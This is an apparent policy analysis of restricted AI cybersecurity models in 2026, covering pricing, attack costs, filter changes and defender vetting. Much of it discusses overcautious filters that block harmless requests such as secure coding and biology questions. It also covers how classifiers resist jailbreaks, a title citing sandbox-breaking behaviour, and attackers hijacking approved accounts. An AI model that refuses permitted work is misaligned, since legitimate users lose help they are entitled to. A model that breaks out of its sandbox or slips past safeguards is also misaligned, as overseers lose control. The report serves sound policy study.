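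Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points (standard error 0.435), or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the decline was in zero-days, flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public.

However, both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months. Before the launch, that was 1.7% of the roughly 380 disclosed each month. If the total doubles and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls to under 0.9% even though no attacks have been prevented. Mosk attributes the lower share to this dilution and calls it suggestive rather than established.

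Attackers mostly ignored the additional flaws, which is still good news. Researchers and others published exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws roughly in proportion to disclosures, so attackers had more of it to use. VulnCheck similarly found that by November, attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. But both results come from flaws that had been public for only a few months.

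Mosk's study can't establish whether Glasswing prevented attacks by finding flaws before attackers did. If it did, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. But the Glasswing firms have only about four a month, and before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days that appeared in the six months after it. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but not a moderate rise or fall. The Chinese comparison is especially weak here, because it includes only eight flaws that attackers exploited within three months of publication. Attacks on Chinese products also take longer to become known, a median of 175 days after publication.

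### Firms without access

Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control set by a private company. The exclusion can also harm people outside those firms. Many of the exploited vulnerabilities in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which criminals infect and link into large networks, so a flaw that a Chinese manufacturer misses can be used against people anywhere. Researchers who move away from the Glasswing firms' code might find some of these flaws, but very few of them work on Chinese products.

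Excluded firms can also benefit if partners share what they learn. At first, Glasswing's confidentiality rules limited this. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had relaxed them to let partners share important findings outside the programme, after lawmakers and others argued that the rules disadvantaged smaller organisations.

These results don't settle whether Anthropic should have restricted the model. Mosk compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that didn't. A general release would have given it to the excluded firms, outside researchers and attackers at the same time, and no group in the data experienced that. A large benefit from access supports giving defenders a head start, but it also means the excluded firms missed a large benefit. The finding that attacks didn't increase comes from a period when, as far as Mosk knows, attackers lacked the model, so we can't use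 it to predict what they would have done with it.

Anthropic also widened access during the six months after the launch by releasing Fable 5 in June and offering Mythos 5's security abilities to more defenders in August. The later results therefore don't reflect a purely restricted release, even though the Chinese firms remained shut out.

The study also only partly shows how quickly approved defenders turn access into installed patches. It doesn't track installation on users' computers, where the theoretical models of a head start assume much of the delay occurs.

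## What restricted models cost, and what attacks with them cost

In theory, a surcharge keeps attackers away from a restricted model only if it exceeds what they expect to gain, and many defenders can't pay that much. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a surcharge close to that size. Anthropic has charged the same for its public and restricted versions since June 2026. OpenAI charges approved defenders nothing extra for looser filters, but its specially trained cybersecurity models cost at least twice as much per token as the general models they are built on.

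### Price lists from April to November 2026

Developers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens, with input first. The dates are for the restricted versions.

| Date | Public version | Price | Restricted version | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | Claude Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 |
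| May | GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not published |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | Claude Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30, then $4 / $20 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | $12.50 / $75 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | GPT-6 Cyber | $20 / $100 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 |

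LLM Stats, a site that tracks AI models, pointed out that Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6. Anthropic published this price on its Project Glasswing page, but according to WaveSpeedAI's *Mythos Pricing and Access*, partners paid it only after using up their free credits.

Since June, the prices of Anthropic's two versions have matched in nearly every detail. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list from the end of August, gives the same discounts for both on work that can wait and on text the model has already read. The one difference was on Amazon's cloud service, where regional processing, which adds 10% to the price of either version, was optional for Fable but required for Mythos 5.

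Anthropic's Opus models are also public but less capable, and they cost about half as much as Fable. Opus 4.8, which answers the security requests that Fable's filters block, costs $5 and $25, as does Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20.

### OpenAI's surcharge

OpenAI was slow to publish prices for its cyber models. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* found no public price for GPT-5.5-Cyber. When GPT-5.6-Cyber came out in August, Kharisma (2026) reported in *GPT-5.6-Cyber pricing* that OpenAI's price list still named a model two generations old, with its price left blank. Kharisma expected OpenAI to keep withholding the price because publishing it would suggest that anyone could buy the model, but OpenAI soon published prices of $12.50 and $75. Park (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Cyber Makes Offensive AI a Premium Product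 Category* that these were 2.5 times the prices of Daybreak Blue, the tier with looser filters.

Daybreak Blue customers pay the ordinary price of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI doesn't charge extra for lifting the filters. The surcharge applies to a model trained both to accept requests that Sol declines and to handle some of them better. We can't tell from the price how much of the surcharge is for each change.

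The surcharge hasn't closely followed how dangerous the models are. OpenAI cut Sol's price in a promotion on 21 August, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, but left GPT-5.6-Cyber's price alone. The cyber model then cost 3.75 times as much as Sol for output, although neither model had changed. With the next generation the ratio fell to two, even though OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and had rated its predecessor only High, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In dollars, the surcharge rose slightly, from $45 per million output tokens at the August launch to $50.

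OpenAI also doesn't charge extra for restricted models in every hazardous field. On its current price list, GPT-6 Rosalind, a restricted model for the life sciences, costs the same as GPT-6 Astra, a public model. GPT-6 Rosalind Research was $15 and $75 on an earlier list for large businesses. Speed can cost more than access to hazardous capabilities. The fastest mode of GPT-6 Astra costs $60 and $300, three times as much as GPT-6 Cyber.

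### What one job costs

Suppose a security team asks a model to examine a large program, and the model reads 20 million tokens and writes 2 million. At Mythos Preview's price, the reading costs 20 × $25 = $500 and the writing costs 2 × $125 = $250, for a total of $750. The same job at other list prices costs:

| Price per million tokens | Models | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| $25 / $125 | Mythos Preview | $750 |
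| $20 / $100 | GPT-6 Cyber | $600 |
| $12.50 / $75 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | $400 |
| $10 / $50 | Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5 and 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | $300 |
| $8 / $40 | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $240 |
| $5 / $25 | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | $150 |
| $4 / $20 | Opus 5.5 | $120 |

The actual bill is often lower because a model reads the same text many times during a long task, and developers charge much less for rereading text stored from an earlier step. Suppose 18 million of the 20 million input tokens are repeats, and the other 2 million are stored for later use at a quarter more than the ordinary input price. The job then costs $143 with Mythos 5, $129.50 with Mythos 5.1 and $103.60 with Mythos 5.2. The September drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 came entirely from a 75% cut in the price of rereading stored text, which the main list prices don't include.

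The cost of a task also depends on how long the model reasons. CloudZero (2026), which sells software for tracking cloud costs, cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per benchmark task at its highest effort setting and $3.10 at its lowest. The higher figure is about twice the cost of Fable 5.1, despite Fable 5.2's lower token price. Adjusting the effort setting can therefore change the cost of a task more than switching between most of the models in the table.

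The difference in cost between OpenAI's cyber models and its general ones may be larger than the difference in their token prices. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer than Sol and use more tokens. On ExploitBench, in the standard setting, Sol with looser filters did best and used tokens more efficiently, so a customer would have paid more for the cyber model and got a worse result.

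A model with a higher token price can also succeed more often. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1%. If every attempt used as many tokens as the job above, a working exploit would cost about $1,240 on average with either model ($600 ÷ 0.485 and $400 ÷ 0.321), because the newer model's higher success rate would almost exactly offset its higher price.

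Approved customers can also choose a cheaper model. Anthropic lets vetted security teams apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 as well as Mythos. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. By November, a vetted team could do the job for $120 with Opus 5.5, which outscored Mythos 5.1 on this test. The same job cost $300 with Mythos 5.1 in September. Small defenders may be able to afford the cheaper model if they can pass the vetting.

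Approved customers have expenses besides tokens. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and it advises customers to run the models in isolated environments, which take engineers time to build and test. A firm can instead hire one of OpenAI's approved partners, but Kharisma points out that the firm then pays for consulting and doesn't get access to the model. For a small team, these costs could easily exceed the $240 or $600 for the job.

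### What successful attacks cost

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) directly measured the cost of an attack in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised this one in every completed run, without human help, at a median cost of $168. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and compromising it required original security research.

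The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than intended. A criminal using the public version would first have to get past the safeguards, and might have to start again if detected on a real network. The $168 is therefore closer to the cost for someone who already has a model without safeguards and is attacking an undefended network.

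The cost of success has fallen mainly because models have become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised this network at any budget AISI tried. On AISI's two earlier ranges, which were small, undefended networks where the attacker already had a foothold, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. At a 30% success rate, each success takes more than three attempts on average, so it costs more than three times as much as it would if every attempt succeeded.

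A surcharge of the size OpenAI uses would still leave the December figure low. If the $168 reflects GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, the same tokens would cost $420 at GPT-6 Cyber's price and $525 at Mythos Preview's. A student could afford any of these. For a ransomware gang that collects $2 million from a successful attack, spending $525 per attempt pays off if at least one attempt in 3,800 succeeds, ignoring its other costs.

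Finding a new weakness in cryptography cost about $100,000 in model usage, roughly 600 times as much as the attack on AISI's network. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The work took the model 60 hours. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

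A bill of $100,000 would stop hobbyists, most students and petty criminals, but not a government intelligence agency, for which a weakness in a widely used signature scheme could be worth far more. A ransomware gang could also afford it, but would need at least a 5% chance of a $2 million ransom to break even. It couldn't collect a ransom using a theoretical weakness in a scheme nobody uses, so it would probably spend the money on ordinary break-ins instead.

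The $100,000 has also become less of an obstacle. If Anthropic counted it at Mythos Preview's list price, the same tokens would cost $40,000 at the June price and $32,000 at the November price. An attacker who only wanted to use the finished result wouldn't have to pay for the research again.

Price could have more effect on criminals who attack many small businesses, because they pay for the model's work on each network. If an attack costs $168 and one victim in 100 pays, the criminal needs an average ransom of $16,800 to break even. Doubling the token price raises this to $33,600, so a business that could pay at most $20,000 is no longer worth attacking. This protection may not last long. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the best open-weight models are only months behind frontier models and cost much less to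 run.

Even a very high price wouldn't deter an attacker who logs in as an approved customer, because the defender who owns the account gets the bill, including the surcharge. The defender may discover the theft by noticing the unexpected spending.

### Why Mythos Preview cost so much

Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous and unusually expensive, but its price was probably not a safety measure. When Anthropic introduced a safer public version in June, it cut the price of the restricted version by 60% and charged the same for both, while still restricting access through vetting. The lower price didn't reflect weaker hacking skills, since Anthropic told Glasswing partners that Mythos 5, the restricted version, would be comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger.

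The cost of running the model is a more likely explanation. WaveSpeedAI quotes a leaked draft in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and predicted that it would be expensive for customers too. A company has commercial reasons to say this about an expensive product, but Anthropic wrote the draft before the release, and later prices fit the explanation. Better hardware and software can reduce running costs, and a developer can pass the savings on to customers of both versions.

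Mythos Preview's price also looks less exceptional next to older models. It cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, but only two thirds more than Anthropic's Opus 4.1, which any customer could buy at $15 and $75.

Scarce computing capacity probably contributed as well. A developer whose computers can't meet demand can raise the price, limit use or make customers wait. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and included it in subscriptions for only the first two weeks. After that, subscribers were to buy usage credits until there was enough capacity. This shortage affected a public model with its filters in place, so it was unrelated to hazardous use. The shortage is weaker evidence about the Preview, which had far fewer customers.

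Anthropic may also have charged more because no competitor had an equivalent model in April. Its price cuts came as rivals caught up, and CloudZero reports that the November cut brought Fable 5.2's price below GPT-6 Astra's. We don't know Anthropic's costs, so we can't separate the effect of competition from that of cheaper computing. Either would explain why the prices of both versions fell together.

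OpenAI's surcharge is harder to explain by computing costs, because GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra and presumably costs about as much per token to run. But OpenAI has to recover the cost of the additional training from relatively few customers, and it also has to vet and monitor them. It may instead be charging what security firms are willing to pay. Park also suggests the surcharge might reflect the liability of selling a potential weapon.

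### Credits for defenders

Both companies offset these prices with free usage. Anthropic committed $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, enough for about 133,000 of the $750 jobs above, or about 417,000 at Mythos 5.2's price. A fixed dollar commitment therefore buys more work as prices fall, and it looks more generous when the list price is high. Its cost to the developer is also uncertain. Free usage costs little more than the electricity if computers would otherwise be idle, but it displaces sales to paying customers if capacity is short.

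Anthropic's later $35 million in credits for helping maintainers is called the Defender Advantage Fund. OpenAI initially committed $10 million in credits and now offers defenders $1 billion, according to its *Daybreak* page. If defenders spent all of it on GPT-6 Cyber, it would pay for about 1.7 million jobs like the one above. Approved open-source projects can also get subscriptions and credits through OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative, according to Kharisma.

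Defenders may use much less than the sums these companies offer. Volunteer maintainers are mainly short of time, so credits that only pay for finding more vulnerabilities could add to their backlog of unpatched ones.

Credits are still better targeted than price cuts. A credit goes only to the organisations a developer selects, whereas Anthropic's price cut for its restricted model also made it cheaper for any attacker who had got through the vetting.

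## How filters changed after launch, and what rivals did

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic cut Fable's price and also changed its filters several times. It tightened them in July after a US government order, but most of the other changes let more requests through. A developer that fears losing customers has a reason to loosen its filter, as the model of filter strictness predicts. But it may also block fewer requests because it has built a better classifier or decided that some kinds of work are safe to allow.

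### Why fewer blocks can mean different things

Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter blocks 1,000 security requests a month. Attackers send 100 of them. Another 200 ask for help finding flaws in source code, which the developer's rules forbid. The other 700 are harmless requests that the classifier misjudges or that fall within the safety margin. The developer then introduces a new filter and announces that it blocks 60% fewer requests. Either of these new filters would fit the announcement:

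| Blocked requests | Old filter | New filter, more accurate | New filter, less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Finding flaws in source code | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless requests | 700 | 300 | 330 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |

In both cases the developer has narrowed its ban by allowing users to search for flaws. The more accurate filter still stops every attack it stopped before, while the less sensitive one lets 30 through. Customers would hardly notice the difference, and outsiders can detect it only if the developer publishes a miss rate or they attack the filter themselves.

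### The record for Fable

Anthropic's main changes in 2026 were these:

| Date | Change | Reported effect on customers | Evidence on missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing |
| 11 June | New treatment of requests to develop frontier language models | Customers see the fallback | Not relevant |
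| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More blocks | Stops one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases |
| 7 August | New biology rules and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No rate given |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which may look for flaws in source code | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users | Almost no misses on Anthropic's own test set |
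| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust |

The 11 June change, recorded in a changelog (Anthropic, 2026), replaced the silent downgrade with a visible one. The July figure comes from *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) and covers only the technique that prompted the government's order.

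Anthropic planned from the start to loosen the filters, and in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it promised to reduce false positives as fast as it could.

### Biology in August

Fable 5 originally blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), building a more precise filter first would have delayed the public release by weeks or months.

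The biology classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and what to allow. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Customers can now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms or a biology lesson with much less risk of a fallback.

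The ban on dual-use biology stayed in place. Fable still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design instead of answering them itself. Anthropic says professional biologists and drug developers therefore can't yet use it for their research. The newly permitted requests came from the safety margin, the group of blocked requests that the company had always considered very likely harmless.

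A smaller margin gives less protection against narrow jailbreaks, but a classifier that draws finer distinctions can make up for this. Anthropic says it built such a classifier and verified that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Without miss rates from before and after the change, we can't tell whether the new classifier fully offset the smaller margin.

### Cybersecurity in September

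Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 had 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. The 85% figure probably repeats the August improvement, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the model kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. The cybersecurity figure was new, but it isn't a false-positive rate because it includes justified interventions.

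Part of the fall came from a narrower ban. Any customer may now ask Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is what programmers write. Fable still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. But a hospital that wants to check a device it has bought may have only the binary, and an attacker can read the source code of any open-source program.

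Test results in the same document suggest why Anthropic could permit the search for flaws but not the writing of exploits. In one test, models had to find a flaw in open-source software and turn it into the beginnings of an exploit:

| | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the model found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Top scores for exploiting it | 17 | 13 | 4 |

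The filters on Opus 5, a public model, already allowed users to search source code for flaws. Fable 5.1, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5.1, therefore gave attackers little help with finding flaws beyond what Opus 5 offered. But in a test on Firefox, Mythos 5.1 was better at exploiting flaws, producing working exploits in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

The filter also got better at recognising defensive work. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, which involved tasks such as secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to incidents. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, though more than Opus 5's. Anthropic had never meant to block such work, so the narrower ban can't explain this part of the fall in blocking.

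Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to security. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic along with the probe's result and decides whether to block it. Anthropic trained the classifiers mostly on long agentic tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

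Anthropic published the recall of Fable 5.1's filter, which is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags. The filter reached the ceiling of Anthropic's test, so it missed almost nothing in the test. But that result can't show whether the filter has become weaker against attacks that the test leaves out. Anthropic also says that it found no jailbreak of critical severity and that bypassing the safeguards is extremely difficult but possible.

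Outside tests confirm that Fable 5.1 blocked less than Fable 5, but they don't confirm the exact size of the drop. In the study by Saban and colleagues, Fable 5.1 refused about half as many tasks as Fable 5. Some harmless work still set off the filter. As paddo points out, cybersecurity safeguards caused Fable 5.1 to score 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with security.

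### Fable 5.2 in November

Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, or about 55% fewer overall, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The figures come from early testing in Anthropic's chat application, its programming tool and Cowork, another of its applications. If all blocks were for cybersecurity or biology, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's were for cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

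Taken at face value, two successive cuts of 60% leave 16 of every 100 original cybersecurity blocks, and cuts of 85% and 40% leave 9 of every 100 biology blocks. These totals are rough because the September figure applied only to some users and the tests may have covered different mixes of customers. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, so the cuts mainly helped people doing other work.

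It is unclear from the reported figures whether the change came from better classification, a narrower ban, or a smaller margin. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, but gives no miss rate to support it.

The argument for letting everyone search for flaws has also weakened. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. According to Anthropic, a security firm found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. If Fable 5.2 still searches source code for any customer, attackers may be able to use it to find flaws that no other public model would find. Anthropic originally classified finding such flaws as high-risk.

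Anthropic also widens access without changing the filter. Customers on its Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security even if they haven't joined the Cyber Verification Program. Claude Security scans code for flaws, suggests patches for people to review and tracks whether customers fix the flaws. Customers can use the restricted model to find flaws this way, but they can't give it arbitrary instructions.

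### OpenAI and Google

On 1 September, the day Anthropic eased its restrictions on searching for flaws, OpenAI rated its forthcoming model Astra as Critical and narrowed access to it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt*, observes that the two companies drew opposite conclusions from the same ability. However, OpenAI was judging a different model, and its rating covered exploiting flaws, which Anthropic still blocked, as well as finding them.

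OpenAI has loosened its filters mostly for vetted customers. In May, a customer who asked the public GPT-5.5 for an exploit might see a warning inviting them to rephrase the request or apply for trusted access. Vetted customers could use the same model to reverse-engineer compiled software, analyse malware and check patches. OpenAI said the looser filters still blocked requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or break into other people's systems.

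In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5-Cyber with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is more advanced according to *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI withheld some of Astra's security capability from the general public, then offered approved defenders GPT-6 Cyber. It says it expects access to broaden as its identity checks and monitoring improve.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict different uses, so a customer could find either company's products stricter depending on the job. In the Android test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never refused to write exploits, while Claude models often refused or hit a filter.

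Google has also limited access to a leading model. Only selected users could try Gemini 4 Carbon when Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, three weeks later. The limited release may reflect scarce computing capacity or unfinished testing, so it is weak evidence that Google has a policy on dangerous capabilities.

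Filters also differ in strength between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison prepared in July, found that some developers' safeguards cost more than a hundred times as much to defeat as others'.

### Moonshot and the gap to open-weight models

To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% as a result. In a simple race to loosen filters, a challenger would instead sell the model that refuses least.

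Moonshot planned to let people download the model, and it published the parameters on 4 November. A classifier was no use for a downloadable model, so Moonshot had to limit the model's hacking ability before release. This weakens the model for every user, including a volunteer maintainer who turns to an open-weight model after failing another company's vetting. A determined attacker, however, may be able to restore some of the missing knowledge with extra training.

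The removal also gave up only about a sixth of the new model's improvement on the same test. Moonshot's previous model scored 33%, and the new one would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal. Attackers therefore still got a much better free model than they had before.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, and The Decoder later put the gap at four months for cybersecurity. By the institute's estimate, open-weight models would match Fable 5's June abilities between October 2026 and January 2027. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December.

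On easier tasks, other models may be as capable as Fable 5. When Anthropic investigated a report that Fable 5 had found several vulnerabilities and shown how to exploit one, it gave the same work to other models. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. A filter on such tasks hinders defenders somewhat and barely slows attackers. That is a safety reason to narrow the ban, separate from any wish to keep customers.

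### Framework clauses about competitors

Some developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, include commitments that depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. Anthropic's current policy makes some commitments conditional on other developers doing the same.

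*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Several companies measured the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. The review warns that this practice could weaken standards across the industry.

Suppose, hypothetically, that every developer will release a model as long as it raises the existing level of risk by no more than 5%. Ten releases could each meet this standard and together raise the risk by 63%, because each developer measures from the level left by the previous release. A fixed limit on risk would eventually stop the increase.

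Most companies lack such a limit. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable threshold, and some had weakened commitments over time without a clear justification. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with Anthropic's the highest.

California law could make these documents more binding, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation of its own framework. But a promise to do something "as appropriate" is hard to violate, and it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. The review also assesses only written commitments, not what companies do, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their rules since.

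These clauses probably had little to do with the changes to Fable. Anthropic explained the August and September changes by citing harmless uses and better classifiers, not a rival's weaker protection. The frameworks also concern catastrophes, whereas much of what the changes allow is routine, such as explaining a blood test or reviewing a program. The clauses would matter more if a rival sold a model like Astra without filters.

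### Evidence of commercial pressure

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the new model, released in September, as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios described the looser filters, lower costs and new privacy protections as ways to retain customers.

The most direct evidence of lost business comes from Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to AI models. He told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one person's account, and his company benefits when customers spread their work over several developers' models. His account also doesn't show how many users switched, or how much the filters mattered to them compared with price.

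Filters also lowered Fable's position in public rankings that buyers use to compare models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. A customer looking only at the lower score would think dozens of cheaper models were better at science.

The effect was much smaller on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Its combined score was 22.0%, which implies the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% overall and was also slightly ahead of Fable's result on the tasks without fallback, so the filters account for only part of Anthropic's deficit.

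Axios also noted in September that many people expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing that month. The expected filing doesn't clearly favour looser filters. A company about to sell shares wants satisfied customers and growing revenue, but it also wants to avoid a publicised attack that could bring another government order. A prospectus has to describe the main risks to the business, and what Anthropic tells investors about blocked requests would be better evidence than the timing of the filing.

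### Competition, engineering and feedback as causes

Improved engineering is the most likely explanation for the August change. On launch day, Anthropic promised to reduce false positives, and it then spent weeks rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier. If it had only wanted to stop customers from leaving, it could have lowered the classifier's sensitivity in an afternoon. It also kept the ban on professional biology research, although drug developers would presumably be valuable customers.

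User feedback probably influenced which errors Anthropic fixed first. At launch, SC Media reported complaints that the filters blocked requests to read a blog post and to "write secure code". The September release blocked secure coding significantly less. Such complaints help engineers find harmless requests that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not the people complaining are about to leave.

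Competition is a more plausible partial cause of the September change. Anthropic knew that customers were unhappy, advertised the looser filters to them and launched the model while a major OpenAI release was expected. But the main change to the rules only brought Fable into line with Opus 5, Anthropic's own public model. Anthropic had also said in August that its goal had always been to extend these defensive capabilities to as many defenders as it safely could, though a company under commercial pressure might say the same.

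Rivals' behaviour is evidence against a general race to loosen filters. OpenAI held back more of its public model's security ability as that ability grew, and Moonshot accepted a lower hacking score for its model. Developers could still be competing over harmless requests, where they can please customers without helping attackers. Competition may also have encouraged engineering work on the filters, as the filter model predicts.

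The November change is the hardest to attribute. Anthropic reported a large fall in blocks while it faced stronger rivals and was cutting its prices, and it supported the report with a general assurance about robustness. Outside testers could establish whether the filter had become more accurate or merely more lenient by running the same secret set of attacks against Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

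## Who is admitted, and what security professionals say

Even after the September changes to Fable's filters, the safeguards on Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals who want a leading model for this work must apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which decide who qualifies.

### From invitations to applications

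In April, Anthropic chose which organisations got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, starting with eleven named partners and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. When it added about 150 organisations in June, Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small hospital couldn't meet that standard, even if its security team were trustworthy.

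Smaller organisations could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic launched in April alongside Claude Opus 4.7. Approved teams got looser filters on Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less capable model families, but no access to Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two schemes into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, all of which include access to Mythos. Claims Journal reported that Glasswing members would move into the top tier.

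Admission to the new tiers depends mainly on an applicant's identity, security and work, so the hospital can now apply. OpenAI has relied on such checks for longer. In April, when only a few dozen organisations had Mythos Preview, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

### The rules in late 2026

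The Anthropic rows in this table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, and the OpenAI rows from OpenAI's overview of Daybreak:

| Tier | Who may apply | Work covered | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | None by default | Two days |
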